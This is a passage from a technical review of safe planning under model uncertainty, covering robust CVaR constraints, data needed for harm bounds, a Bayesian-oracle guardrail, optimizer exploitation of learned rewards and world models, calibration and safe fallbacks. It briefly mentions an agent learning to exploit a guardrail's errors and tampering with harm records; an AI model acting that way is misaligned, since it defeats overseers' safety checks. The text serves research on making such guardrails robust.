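2. If g changes by at most L for each unit of movement in the outcome, so does max(g − t, 0). Its expected value therefore rises by at most L · ε(x) anywhere in the Wasserstein set.
3. The formula divides this rise by β, so

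worst-case CVaR_β ≤ nominal CVaR_β + L · ε(x)/β

*Shift-Aware Gaussian-Supremum Validation for Wasserstein-DRO CVaR Portfolios* (2025) gives this proof for investment losses.

If all nominal outcomes lie at distance d from a flat unsafe boundary, g can be −d with L = 1, and the required margin is again ε(x)/β. The two constraints differ when some nominal outcomes are already unsafe. Suppose that, of the ten worst among 1,000 outcomes, nine are 3 metres short of the boundary and one is 50 metres beyond it. This action satisfies the chance constraint with α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, because the distances add up to 27, more than the required 20. But it violates the CVaR constraint, because nominal CVaR is already positive at (50 − 27)/10 = 2.3, and the penalty adds another 2. Chen and colleagues show that replacing a chance constraint with CVaR can lead to much worse objective values. The stricter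 constraint may be worth a worse objective value when harms vary greatly in severity.

The controller of Micheli and colleagues combines a CVaR constraint with the radius that grows with average distance from past plans (for example, 0.01 plus 0.01 times that distance). They prove that, with the chosen confidence, any plan that satisfies the robust constraint also satisfies the CVaR limit under the true distribution.

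| Average distance to past plans | Radius | Margin for β = 20% | Margin for β = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 6 |

The radius is convex in the plan, so the set of permitted plans is also convex for the constraint functions that Micheli and colleagues consider. They note that the worst-case distribution may differ between the cost and the constraint, which adds extra caution.

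The simulation used β = 20%, so even a correct set would have limited the probability of harm only to 20%. The controller could also violate the constraint at a very high penalty, so that it always had a plan to carry out. The guarantee does not apply at steps when it does so. A system with a hard limit needs a fallback known to be safe, because every available action may fail the constraint.

### How much data a 1% limit needs

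Take the earlier problem with S = 10 states, A = 4 actions and δ = 5%, and add a harm limit of α = 1%. The planner has never observed harm after a particular state-action pair, so the nominal probability is zero, and the total variation radius must be at most 1%. With the count-based radius given earlier, this requires

N = S · log(SA/δ) / (8α²) = 10 × 6.68 / 0.0008, or about 84,000

observations of that one pair. With fewer, the planner must reject the action.

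The earlier binomial bound, which covers the harmful event alone, needs far less data. If the true probability of harm were above α, the chance of n observations without harm would be less than (1 − α)ⁿ. The union bound over 40 pairs requires this chance to be at most δ/40, so

n = log(SA/δ) / (−log(1 − α)) = 6.68 / 0.01005, or about 665

If the planner has observed harm once, the figure rises to about 895. The gap between the two methods widens as the limit gets stricter, because the first method's requirement grows with 1/α² and the second's grows roughly with 1/α.

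| Harm limit per action | Observations for the general set | Observations for the harmful event alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84,000 | 665 |
| 0.1% | 8.4 million | 6,700 |
| 0.01% | 840 million | 67,000 |

The last row matters for long tasks, because keeping the total probability of harm at 1% over 100 actions requires a limit of about 0.01% per action.

Lowering δ adds comparatively little to the requirements. Cutting it from 5% to 0.1% raises those in the first row to about 132,000 and 1,054. This is usually worth doing, since the overall probability of harm can be as high as α + δ.

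The simpler bound contains no information about the other outcomes, so it cannot provide a worst-case expected cost. It also covers only harm that follows the action directly. An action may be harmless in itself but lead to an icy slope where a crash is hard to avoid, so the planner also needs a limit on the probability of reaching the slope.

The analyst must also define harm before looking at the data. Picking a bad outcome because it never occurred in the record, and then applying the bound to it, ignores the other outcomes that might have been missing by chance. Applying the union bound to all 1,022 possible events at each pair solves this problem. About 1,355 observations are then enough to bound the probability of each unobserved event at 1%.

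Both bounds assume independent observations under unchanged conditions, and a record that shows harm whenever it occurs.

### The most cautious plausible hypothesis

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, starts from a list of complete theories of how the world produces the data, rather than a ball around one nominal distribution. Each theory has a prior probability and predicts the probability of harm for any action. Bayes' rule updates these priors to posteriors as data arrive. A guardrail then rejects an action if any theory that is still plausible predicts too high a probability of harm.

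A theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least a fraction κ of the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. The main result is that if κ is below δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm is at most the highest prediction among the plausible theories for every action and at every time.

1. If the data come from the true theory, the reciprocal of its posterior does not rise on average. Ville's inequality, a bound on how high such a quantity is likely to climb, then gives a probability of at most δ that the posterior ever falls below δ times the prior.
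2. Otherwise the posterior stays above κ, so the true theory always counts as plausible.
3. The highest harm prediction among the plausible theories is then at least as high as that of the true theory.

The data need not be independent, so the agent's own past actions can generate them. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result about the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. That theory's prediction is eventually an upper bound on the true probability of harm, but the theorem does not give the number of observations required.

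The plausible theories' predictions for an action form an ambiguity set, and nobody has to specify its radius. The set is narrow where the data have left only theories with similar predictions, and wide where the predictions still differ. This helps in the earlier box example, where the distance-based radius failed. Suppose there are 100 equally likely theories, which place the edge of the table at 1, 2, …, 100 cm. Pushes of up to 48 cm without a fall leave 53 of them. Three of these predict a fall for a push of 51 cm, so the posterior average is 5.7%. The guardrail still rejects the push because the highest prediction is 100%. It also rejects a push of 49 cm, which is safe because the true edge is at 50 cm.

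The protection depends on which theories are on the list. If none of them includes an edge, the guardrail predicts no fall at any distance. The theorem assumes that the list contains the true theory, that this theory has a prior above zero, and that someone can choose κ small enough without knowing which theory is true. It also takes the definition of harm as given and the posteriors as exact.

A longer list of theories makes the guardrail more cautious, but not by much. With 1,000 equally likely theories and δ = 5%, κ must be below 0.00005. After about 985 observations without harm, a theory that predicts a 1% chance of harm each time is no longer plausible if a rival theory predicts no harm. The number of observations is log(1,000/δ) divided by −log(1 − α), the same formula as for the harmful event alone, with theories in place of state-action pairs.

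Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms and 1,024 possible reward patterns. The machine exploded if a single reward exceeded the average reward of the best arm, and each game lasted up to 25 steps. With κ close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were common, while with κ close to 0, it rejected almost every action and the agent earned little. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the posterior average. The theorem gives no guarantee in this test unless κ is below 1/1,024, where the guardrail is overcautious. Explosions were frequent even with a guardrail that knew the true theory when it allowed a 10% risk at each step, because the chance of an explosion over 25 such steps is 93%.

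The theory-based approach can also address tampering with the records. One theory might predict actual harm and another only recorded harm. Both fit the data equally well while the recording works, so both are likely to stay plausible if κ is small enough. If the theory of actual harm counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper.

Bengio and colleagues list several problems that remain before anyone could use such a guardrail on a powerful AI system: limiting its overcaution, computing the posteriors, finding the most cautious plausible theory quickly enough, working with partial theories, and turning an ordinary-language description of harm into something that can be assigned a probability. They expect neural networks to do much of this estimation. A network's errors would void the guarantee, and the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit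 those errors.

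## What happens as the optimizer searches harder

Every guarantee so far depends on a radius, a margin or a list of theories that could be wrong. If the radius is too small for a few actions, an optimizer will rarely come across one of them when comparing ten candidates, but probably will when comparing ten thousand.

### Actions whose radius is too small

Suppose the radius is too small for a share q of candidates, and the optimizer draws N candidates independently. The chance that it meets at least one of them is

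1 − (1 − q)^N

With q = 0.1%, this is about 1% for 10 candidates and 99.995% for 10,000.

The optimizer does not always choose such an action when it finds one. Let an action's score be its estimated value minus the penalty for its radius. If the action's true value is v, its estimate is too high by e and its penalty is b, the score is v + e − b. This score exceeds the true value only when e is greater than b, and the optimizer chooses the action if the score is higher than every other action's. It therefore chooses a poor action only if the error is large enough to make up for both the penalty and the action's low value.

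For example, suppose the overrated actions all have a true value of 0 and the same score, either 3 or 5. The scores of the other actions follow a standard normal distribution and never exceed their true values.

| Candidates | Chance of meeting an overrated action | Chance of choosing one that scores 3 | Chance of choosing one that scores 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 8.3% | 9.5% |
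| 1,000 | 63% | 16% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | almost 0% | 99.7% |

If the overrated actions score 3, searching harder hurts only up to a point. The best of 10,000 correctly rated actions scores 3.85 on average, so the optimizer nearly always chooses it, and its true value matches its score. If the overrated actions score 5, a search over 10,000 candidates almost always picks a worthless action, while a search over 10 finds one worth about 1.5 or more on average.

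More ordinary errors are less dangerous than rare, very large ones because the overestimate they cause grows slowly with search. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the candidates have similar true values and independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the overestimate of the chosen one grows roughly like σ · √(2 log N). The exact averages are 1.54σ for 10 candidates and 3.85σ for 10,000. Searching a thousand times as many candidates therefore makes the overestimate only 2.5 times as large, and a moderately larger penalty can offset it.

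Many optimizers follow the slope of the score, or sample more densely where earlier candidates scored well, instead of drawing candidates independently. They can reach an overrated region after far fewer evaluations than the formula suggests.

### Can an imperfect model rank policies correctly?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies a stricter requirement, that the model should never prefer the worse of two policies. Let J_T(π) be the expected discounted reward of policy π when T gives the transition probabilities. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable, relative to a set of policies and a reward function, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

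J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

If T is the real environment and T′ is the world model, the planner ranks π′ above π, although π is better in the real environment. The definition is adapted from one that Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022 for reward hacking, with transition models replacing reward functions.

The main theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1, and a policy set with an open subset, meaning that the set contains some randomized policy together with all small changes to its action probabilities. Under these assumptions, any two models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

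A policy's value changes smoothly with its action probabilities, so the proof compares the slopes under the two models. If some small change in the probabilities raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other, the policies just before and after the change form an exploiting pair. If no such change exists for any policy, the two models must rank all policies in the same order.

Restricting the planner to good policies does not avoid the problem, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies whose value is within a fixed distance of the best. It covers nearly deterministic policies too. The theorem does not apply to a finite list of policies. The paper gives a three-policy example in which no two models can disagree without one being exploitable, but only because every possible model ranks those three policies identically. General conditions that would settle the question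 for finite lists are not known.

The theorem is weaker than its title may suggest. It proves that a reversal exists somewhere in the policy set, but the reversal could be tiny, and the optimizer might never choose either policy. The paper therefore adds a second theorem about reversals larger than ε under both models. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the two models at any state-action pair. No reversal larger than ε is possible if

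1/(1 − γ) ≤ [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

The left side is the effective planning horizon. With δ = 1% and ε = 1, the right side is 11, so a planner with γ = 0.9, whose horizon is 10, is safe from such reversals. With γ = 0.99 and the same model, the theorem excludes only reversals larger than about 50, and values can range from 0 to 100. The bound is tight because some pairs of models reach it.

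Action-dependent sets can still provide guarantees despite these results, because these guarantees do not require a correct ranking. In the earlier example with three actions, the decision-maker chose B although the untested C might have been better. If C were better, the ranking would be reversed, but B's expected cost would still be at most 9. The paper draws the same distinction when it describes robust Markov decision processes as limiting how bad a value can be rather than preserving the order of policies.

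Action-dependent sets can improve on the second theorem. The theorem's δ is the largest error at any state-action pair, so if the model could be completely wrong about even one pair, δ rises to 1 and the safe horizon falls to 1 + ε, barely more than one step. If each pair has its own radius, that pair adds a large penalty only to policies that use it.

### Harder search with a learned reward

Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured the effect of harder search directly in *Goodhart in the Planner*. Their planner used the true simulator to predict the results of its actions, so the experiments mainly concern errors in a learned reward, not in learned dynamics. They trained a separate network, the scorer, on comparisons of short clips to rate how good each state and action is.

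At each step, the planner generates 256 noisy variations on the plan of a cloned policy, which imitates recorded behaviour. The scorer rates each variation over the next 20 steps. The planner then averages the variations, with weights proportional to exp(score/λ), and carries out the first action of the averaged plan. "Harder search" here means lowering the temperature λ, which puts more weight on the top-scoring plans, while keeping the number of candidates the same.

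The tasks included two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and a simulated arm that opens a drawer or slides a plate. This table gives the average true return.

| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
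| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

With the human labels, hard search never opened the drawer in 20 runs, while the cloned policy opened it every time. On Hopper, part of the loss does not come from the scorer. Even with the true reward, hard search does worse than the cloned policy, because a plan that looks good for 20 steps can still end in a fall. Hard search helped in one task, opening a window, where it raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392.

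The usual test of a scorer, on labelled data, did not predict how well it would judge the planner's own proposals. The drawer scorer with 500 labels picked the better clip in 88% of held-out pairs, but its scores for the proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with true return. The Hopper scorer did much worse on the labelled data, with a correlation of 0.08 for single steps, yet reached 0.66 on the proposals. The scorer trained on human labels had the highest held-out accuracy, 97%, but it also failed, which Bakshi and Bose traced to 55 pairs that the labeller could not tell apart. Hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when they put all 300 pairs in their true order, but in none when they kept only the pairs the labeller had decided. A planner compares many similar plans, so its scorer has to order close pairs correctly, and a test on easy pairs does not measure that.

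Increasing the number of candidates had a similar effect in another experiment, where a scorer picked the best of N noisy copies of the cloned action. With 500 labelled pairs, the scorer's pick from 16 copies earned 530 on the drawer task, compared with 755 for a single noisy copy. With 2,000 pairs, the scorer's pick beat a single copy for every N tested.

In a smaller check, the planner used a learned dynamics model with the true reward. Hard search still beat the cloned policy, with returns of 688 on HalfCheetah and 1,013 on the drawer. When the reward was learned too, harder search lowered the return again, so in these two tasks the damage came from the learned reward.

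### Harder search with a learned world model

Other experiments show that errors in the world model itself can also lead to poor decisions, depending on the training data. In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) trained a video model to predict the results of a robot's pushes on a table. Most of the training clips showed a default action, and the team varied the share that showed other actions. They measured regret on a scale where 0 is the best available action and 1 is a random one.

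| Share of other actions in the data | Model | Regret with 16 candidates | Regret with 128 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Standard | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 5% | Reweighted | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| 0.5% | Standard | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The reweighted model gives more weight in training to rare actions and to those the planner tends to choose. With moderate data, eight times as many candidates roughly halved its regret. With very little data, its regret was poor and barely changed with more candidates, going from 0.75 to 0.77. This is evidence that search stops helping, but not that it does much harm. One likely reason is that all the candidates were ordinary pushes.

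Jia and colleagues explain why more search helps some planners and not others. A planner can fail because it never tries a good plan, or because the model scores a bad plan higher. To distinguish these causes, they took tasks with a known solution and checked whether the model scored that solution above every plan the planner had tried. In PushT, a block-pushing task, the known solution scored higher in 17 of 20 failures, so the search had been too weak. In Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, it never did. The scoring rule worked well on images of what actually happened in Metaworld, but was close to chance on the model's predictions.

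A search four times as large brought the real outcome closer to the goal only where weak search was the problem, and the improvement was clear for only one of the models. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) also reports that a single plan on PushT succeeded in 12.5% of episodes with a small search and 67.4% with a larger one that used the same scores. But whether plans fail because of search or scoring does not depend on the task alone. When Jia and colleagues stored the PushT models at lower numerical precision, most failures became scoring failures.

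Gradient-based search can go wrong even when the starting plans are reasonable. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied a planner for a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The planner improves its plans by following the slope of a fixed world model's score. They carried out its plans from 720 saved states after different numbers of search steps. The true distance to the goal, measured in the model's feature space, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps and to 22.8 after 30, then rose to 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, and the gap between the two grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

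The same model could no longer rank the plans this search produced. The average rank correlation between predicted and true distance was −0.03 for those plans, compared with 0.41 for action sequences from the training data. A novelty-dependent radius should prevent this pattern, since the model was informative only near its training data.

Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, found no such difference between gradient-based and sampling-based search. The gradient-based planner starts from the result of a small sampling search, then repeatedly solves a simplified version of the problem near its current plan. Younger compared it with two sampling planners that used 128 times as many samples, measuring how far the model's predicted return exceeded the return the robot received on two simulated navigation tasks. The predictions were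 too high for every planner, by 2.05 to 2.19 for ten-step plans and by 2.41 to 2.56 for 30-step plans. The gradient-based planner's error was within the samplers' range or 0.02 above it.

Several differences could explain why this result does not match that of Liu and colleagues:

- The sampling planners also searched hard, with six rounds of at least 65,536 sequences per step. Equal optimism may mean that both kinds of search exploited the model equally.
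- Younger's planner starts from a sampled plan and may move only a limited distance at each step. Without the sampled start, it was the most optimistic planner at the two longer horizons. The planner in the maze started from random actions and had no such limit.
- The robot has only two controls, and the data contain around a million transitions, so there may be few unfamiliar actions to find.
- Younger limited how steeply most of the networks could vary, which makes narrow peaks of false optimism less likely. This can't be the whole explanation, because the ten-step results also include networks without the limit.
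- The network that estimates rewards beyond the end of the plan learned only from actions in the data.

Younger did not test these explanations separately. The study also compares different optimizers at similar computing times, so it does not show how optimism changes when one optimizer searches harder.

### What uniform coverage guarantees

Uniform coverage is the only remedy discussed here whose guarantee does not depend on how hard the optimizer searches. At a level of 95%, the share q of actions whose radius is too small is zero for at least 95% of possible datasets. For those datasets, the optimizer cannot choose such an action, so the earlier bound on the true expected cost of its choice holds however many candidates it tries.

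The union bound is enough for a list of candidates drawn without regard to the errors. But if the optimizer uses early scores to decide where to look next, the ambiguity sets must cover every action it could have reached, not just the ones it evaluated.

The method's weakness is its assumptions. If the true outcome jumps where the analyst assumed it was smooth, as in the earlier example of a box pushed off a table, the radius can be too small throughout a region. The share q is then positive for every dataset, and searching harder makes the optimizer more likely to find that region.

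### Calibration on the optimizer's own choices

Conformal calibration on random cases fails because the optimizer's choices are not random cases. Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, prove that even exact coverage of random cases places no limit on how often the chosen action breaks a constraint. Their example fits in a square:

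1. An action is a pair (u, v) with both numbers between 0 and 1. It is safe if u + v ≤ 1, but the learned model ignores u and accepts any v ≤ 1.
2. The model's error is therefore u. For random actions, a margin of 0.9 covers 90% of the errors, and adding it changes the rule to v ≤ 0.1.
3. An optimizer that prefers large values of both u and v picks (1, 0.1). The sum is 1.1, so the action is unsafe.

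A margin of 0.99 leads to (1, 0.01), which is also unsafe. In the paper's experiments, a margin that covered about 90% of random inputs covered as few as 17% of the optimizer's decisions.

Statisticians often correct for such a mismatch by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. Thind and colleagues prove that this correction is impossible when the learned constraint stops the optimizer from going further and the model's errors have a continuous distribution. The optimizer's choices then lie exactly on the boundary of the permitted region, where a random calibration case falls with probability zero, so no weighting of the calibration cases can reproduce the distribution of the optimizer's choices.

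Their remedy is to calibrate on decisions that the optimizer itself returns. The optimizer solves many problems whose objectives, such as prices or costs, come from a fixed distribution, and a simulator or experiment checks whether each decision is safe. In a simple version, the optimizer solves 299 new problems using a single margin fixed in advance. If every decision is safe, the binomial bound used earlier gives 95% confidence that the probability of an unsafe decision is below 1%.

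This also accounts for how a new radius changes the optimizer's choices, since the test uses the choices made with that radius. With probability at least 1 − δ, every margin that the full method of Thind and colleagues certifies keeps the risk at or below its target. The margin may include a correction that varies with the decision, so the method could also test a radius that depends on novelty.

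The guarantee covers the average risk over objectives from the same distribution, so a particular objective can still lead to an unsafe decision every time. The guarantee also holds only for a fixed procedure, so a margin certified for a search over 10 candidates is not certified for a search over 10,000. Anyone who strengthens the optimizer has to repeat the test. Because the test requires trying the decisions out, it needs a trustworthy simulator or actions that are safe to attempt.

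### Limits on search

The simplest way to limit the search is to cap the number of candidates. Suppose a trusted policy proposes a harmful action with probability p, and the optimizer picks one of N proposals. The chosen action can be harmful only if at least one proposal is, so the probability of harm is at most N · p, however wrong the model may be. With p = 0.1%, the bound is 1% for 10 candidates. For 1,000 or more, it is at least 100% and so guarantees nothing.

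Bakshi and Bose derive a finer limit for expected return. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scorer's error across the proposals, and let w be the factor by which the planner raises or lowers each proposal's probability. Then

true gain ≥ predicted gain − σ · s, where s = √( average of (w − 1)² )

Both gains are relative to picking a plan at random. If the planner chooses at random among the best k of N plans, s is √(N/k − 1), or √(N − 1) for the single best plan (k = 1).

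Suppose the scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 0.5.

| Candidates | Predicted gain of the best plan | Largest possible error, σ · s | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.97 | −2.47 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 50.0 | −46.1 |

The guarantee collapses because the whole error could be in the score of the top plan, even if thousands of other plans are scored accurately. Choosing at random from the highest-scoring quarter of a large set of plans guarantees a gain of about 0.40, however large the set is. The best possible rule weights each plan in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff. If σ is at least as large as the standard deviation of the scores, no selection rule can guarantee a gain, and the planner should not search.

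The planner needs a value for σ to use this limit, but disagreement within an ensemble understated σ by a factor of up to 2.8. Bakshi and Bose have someone rank 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. If the scorer agrees with that person on a share c of the pairs, the estimated correlation is sin(π · (c − ½)), which gives σ as a fraction of the standard deviation of the scores. For example, 75% agreement gives a correlation of 0.71 and a σ of 0.71 standard deviations. The formula assumes normally distributed values. If the estimate does not exceed the true correlation in a given state, the planner's choice there is on average at least as good as a random proposal.

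With pairs ranked by true return, this rule completed the drawer and plate tasks in every run. It was the safest method tested, but its return on both tasks was lower than the cloned policy's without any search, at 86% to 94% of that level. A labeller can't detect mistakes they share with the scorer. When the researcher whose labels had trained the scorer also ranked the pairs, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs, compared with all 10 when the other researcher ranked them.

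Another approach is to limit where the search goes. Liu and colleagues generate plans that resemble recorded behaviour and use the world model to choose among them. With 100 such plans and no gradient steps, the true distance to the goal was 20.2, lower than with gradient search at any step count they tried. CURE, a method from Kim and colleagues, adds candidates only from actions with enough data. It also estimates whether any fixed action could beat the planner's choice, with an allowance that grows with the model's error and the lack of data. Decisions that passed this test had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the others, but only 4% passed when data were scarce. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses data from a safe policy alone to calibrate how far a new policy may depart from it.

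No single limit on search suits every planner. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) looked for the smallest amount of search that gives adequate results, mainly to save computing time. That amount was 3.3% of the full search for one combination of model and task, and 80% for another.

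## The cost of caution and how new data shrink the sets

The penalty for novelty also applies to good unfamiliar actions. In the choice between A, B and C, C's radius is 5 larger than B's, so the robust rule selects an action as unfamiliar as C only if its nominal cost is below 3. The rule rejects any smaller improvement, even if it is real.

### Why the agent never finds out

The robust problem covers a single decision, so it counts an action's possible cost but not the value of what its outcome would teach. An agent that solves the problem again after every decision picks B, observes the outcome and learns more about B. Suppose B's estimate stays at 8 and its radius falls from 1 to 0.5. B's robust cost then falls from 9 to 8.5 while C's stays at 11, so B's advantage over C grows. The agent will try C only if new data leave both A and B with robust costs above 11.

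In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) prove that such failures can happen even when every option starts with some data. In their model, customers arrive one at a time, see all past ratings of two products, and buy the one with the higher score. A pessimistic customer scores a product at its average rating minus a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, much like a count-based radius. With a probability that does not vanish as more customers arrive, all but a few buy the worse product. The total loss then grows in proportion to the number of customers, whereas under the best exploring algorithms it grows only with the logarithm of that number. Pessimistic customers fail with a probability similar to that of customers who simply follow the average rating.

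Optimistic customers score each product at the top of its plausible range, and even a small share of them greatly reduces the loss. An optimist would try C at once, because its best-case cost is −1, versus 7 for B. This is reasonable when a bad choice means a disappointing purchase, but when actions can be dangerous, optimism leads the agent to the ones whose harm is hardest to rule out.

### Three trials of C

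Suppose someone tries C anyway, its estimate stays at 5, and its radius after n trials is 6/√n. B's robust cost stays at 9.

| Trials of C | Radius | Robust cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 4.24 | 9.24 |
| 3 | 3.46 | 8.46 |
| 10 | 1.90 | 6.90 |

The rule chooses C over B from the third trial on. Until then, someone has to override the rule to get C chosen. At each of the first two trials, C's expected cost could be as high as 11, which is 2 above the limit for B. At the third, the difference is only 0.24.

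The risk of the first two trials falls on whoever is exposed to them, such as the first patients to take a drug or the pedestrians near a car performing a new manoeuvre. Most of the benefit goes to later users. A company that keeps the later savings while others bear the early harm has a reason to start trials too soon. If it has to pay for the harm and competitors can copy the results, it may never start them.

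Three trials are enough only because the estimate stays at 5. If C's true cost is 7 and the estimate moves there, C needs ten trials to beat B. If the true cost is 8.5 and the estimate moves there, C needs 145. Anyone who checks after every trial also needs sets that cover the truth at every n, because otherwise a single lucky run could decide the choice. One solution is to allow the nth check an error probability of β/(n(n + 1)), so that the probabilities add up to β. This correction enlarges the radius only slowly as n grows.

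### What information is worth

The value of information is how much an observation improves later decisions. Suppose action B costs exactly 8, action C costs either 5 or 11 with equal probability, and three trials of C reveal which. C also costs 8 on average, so using it once has no expected gain over B. Over 100 uses, trying C three times and then keeping the cheaper action saves 300 if C costs 5 and loses 9 if it costs 11, for an average gain of 145.5.

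A decision-maker who plans all 100 uses together but minimizes only the worst-case cost still never tries C. In the worst case C costs 11, so the trials lose 9 and bring no later saving. Minimizing the worst-case regret instead leads the decision-maker to try C first, because always choosing B can forgo 300, while trying C first can lose at most 9.

Another alternative is to average over the possible models, as *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* does. Its simplest test is a two-armed slot machine. The first arm pays out half the time, and the data contain no plays of the second. The ensemble's disagreement was about ten times as large for the second arm as for the first, so an agent with a large enough uncertainty penalty always played the first. An agent that planned for average return over the ensemble tried the second arm briefly, then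 kept to the better one. Over 100 plays, it did clearly better than the penalized agent when the second arm was better, and slightly worse when it was worse.

On 33 standard datasets, the full method roughly matched the leading conservative methods overall and did best where the recorded behaviour was poor. It still accounts for novelty by cutting off imagined sequences when disagreement gets too high. These tests also took place in simulators, where trying the wrong arm or action harms nobody.

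Information can lower the worst-case cost if the bad outcomes cannot all happen together. Suppose there is a second untested action, D. C and D can each cost 5 or 11, but the evidence shows that at most one of them costs 11. Without a test, each has a worst case of 11, so the decision-maker picks B at 9. Testing C for a fee of 1 brings the total to 6, because D must cost 5 if C turns out to cost 11. If C and D could both cost 11, the worst case with the test would be 10, the fee plus the cost of B, so the decision-maker would not buy the test.

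### Buying observations before the main decision

Jin, Georghiou and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery*, build such purchases into DRO. Their problem has two decision stages with an observation in between:

1. The decision-maker makes the first decisions, including a yes-or-no choice wᵢ for each uncertain quantity. The choice wᵢ = 1 means paying to observe it.
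2. The chosen quantities become known, and the rest stay hidden.
3. The decision-maker makes the remaining decisions, which may depend only on what the observations revealed.

The objective is the worst-case expected cost over a fixed ambiguity set. The first decisions change what the decision-maker knows at the last stage but leave the set unchanged. Jin and colleagues define the set by the range of outcomes and by limits on averages, such as the mean absolute deviation. They expect these limits to come from experts or similar cases, because there are no data on a quantity that nobody has observed. For instance, an agency that has never put sensors on a slope has no soil records from it.

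The exact problem is a four-step game in which the decision-maker and an adversary take turns. To make it manageable, Jin and colleagues fix K candidate plans for the last stage in advance, and the decision-maker uses the best of them after the observations. A fully flexible decision-maker could do at least as well, so the calculated worst case is never too optimistic. Their algorithm proposes a set of observations, computes its worst-case value with a separate search, and adds constraints that steer the next proposal away from poor choices.

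In the main test, a company spreads a budget for research projects over two years. Starting a project in the first year reveals its cost and return. Projects started in the second year earn only part of their return. The company can start each project only once, so it learns a project's return too late to affect the decision about that project. But the return helps it choose among the remaining projects, because all the projects depend on shared risk factors. The revealed costs also show how much of the budget is left.

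This table gives the average improvement in worst-case expected return compared with a single second-year plan that ignores the observations. Each row covers 20 random problems.

| Projects | 2 plans | 3 plans | 4 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.5% | 21.3% | 22.3% |
| 10 | 23.1% | 26.7% | 27.4% |
| 15 | 20.1% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| 20 | 18.7% | 21.6% | 23.6% |

Most of the gain comes from adding a second plan. Within two hours, the algorithm proved its solutions optimal for problems with five projects and for those with ten projects and two plans. In the larger cases, an average gap of 16% to 25% remained between the best solution found and the proven limit. Decisions that used only the range of outcomes, without the limits on averages, were up to 23% worse on average.

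The percentages compare calculated worst cases, not returns on new projects. An observation in this model also reveals a quantity exactly, whereas one trial of C gives a single noisy result. Observing uses money from a budget. If it risked injury instead, the first stage would need its own safety constraint.

### Why a fallback must exist

Caution about C was acceptable because B was available. If the sets have uniform coverage, one familiar action with a tolerable robust cost limits the damage from all the unfamiliar ones. Without such an action, the robust rule still picks the action with the lowest worst-case cost, without checking whether that cost is acceptable. If A and B were unavailable, it would pick C, with a worst-case cost of 11, unless another action had a lower one.

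If all the remaining actions are equally unfamiliar and equally sensitive to errors, they receive the same penalty, as with a fixed radius. The penalty then doesn't change their ranking or reduce the optimizer's curse. If the sets contain every distribution, all the actions can have the same worst case, and the choice depends on how the software breaks ties. If the problem limits the probability of harm, there might be no action that meets the limit.

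Doing nothing is not always a safe fallback. Stopping a car in the fast lane of a motorway is dangerous, and so is withholding treatment from a patient who is getting worse. If the familiar option is itself very harmful, a rule that keeps selecting it avoids the risks of unfamiliar actions but still leads to serious harm.

The fallback must also remain available after the agent acts. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) therefore adds a state to its safe set only if the agent can reach it safely from the current set and return safely afterwards. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) switches to a pessimistic policy, prepared in advance, when the model's uncertainty gets too high. Because the switch depends on uncertainty, it can also interrupt a policy that is safe. Such interruptions should become rarer as the agent collects data.

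### Collecting data where the planner wants to go

New data collected at random shrink the sets slowly, because most of the data concern actions the planner would never choose. Two recent methods collect data near the planner's own choices. Both try to reduce the model errors that make a large radius necessary, though neither computes an ambiguity set.

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) calls the first method online world modelling. A gradient-based planner uses the world model to plan a route between the start and goal of a recorded expert run. A simulator carries out the planned actions and shows where they lead. The result is added to the training data, the model trains on it, and the cycle repeats.

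The experiments started from DINO-WM and tested it on pushing a block and two navigation tasks. The table gives success rates for a gradient-based planner that replans as it goes.

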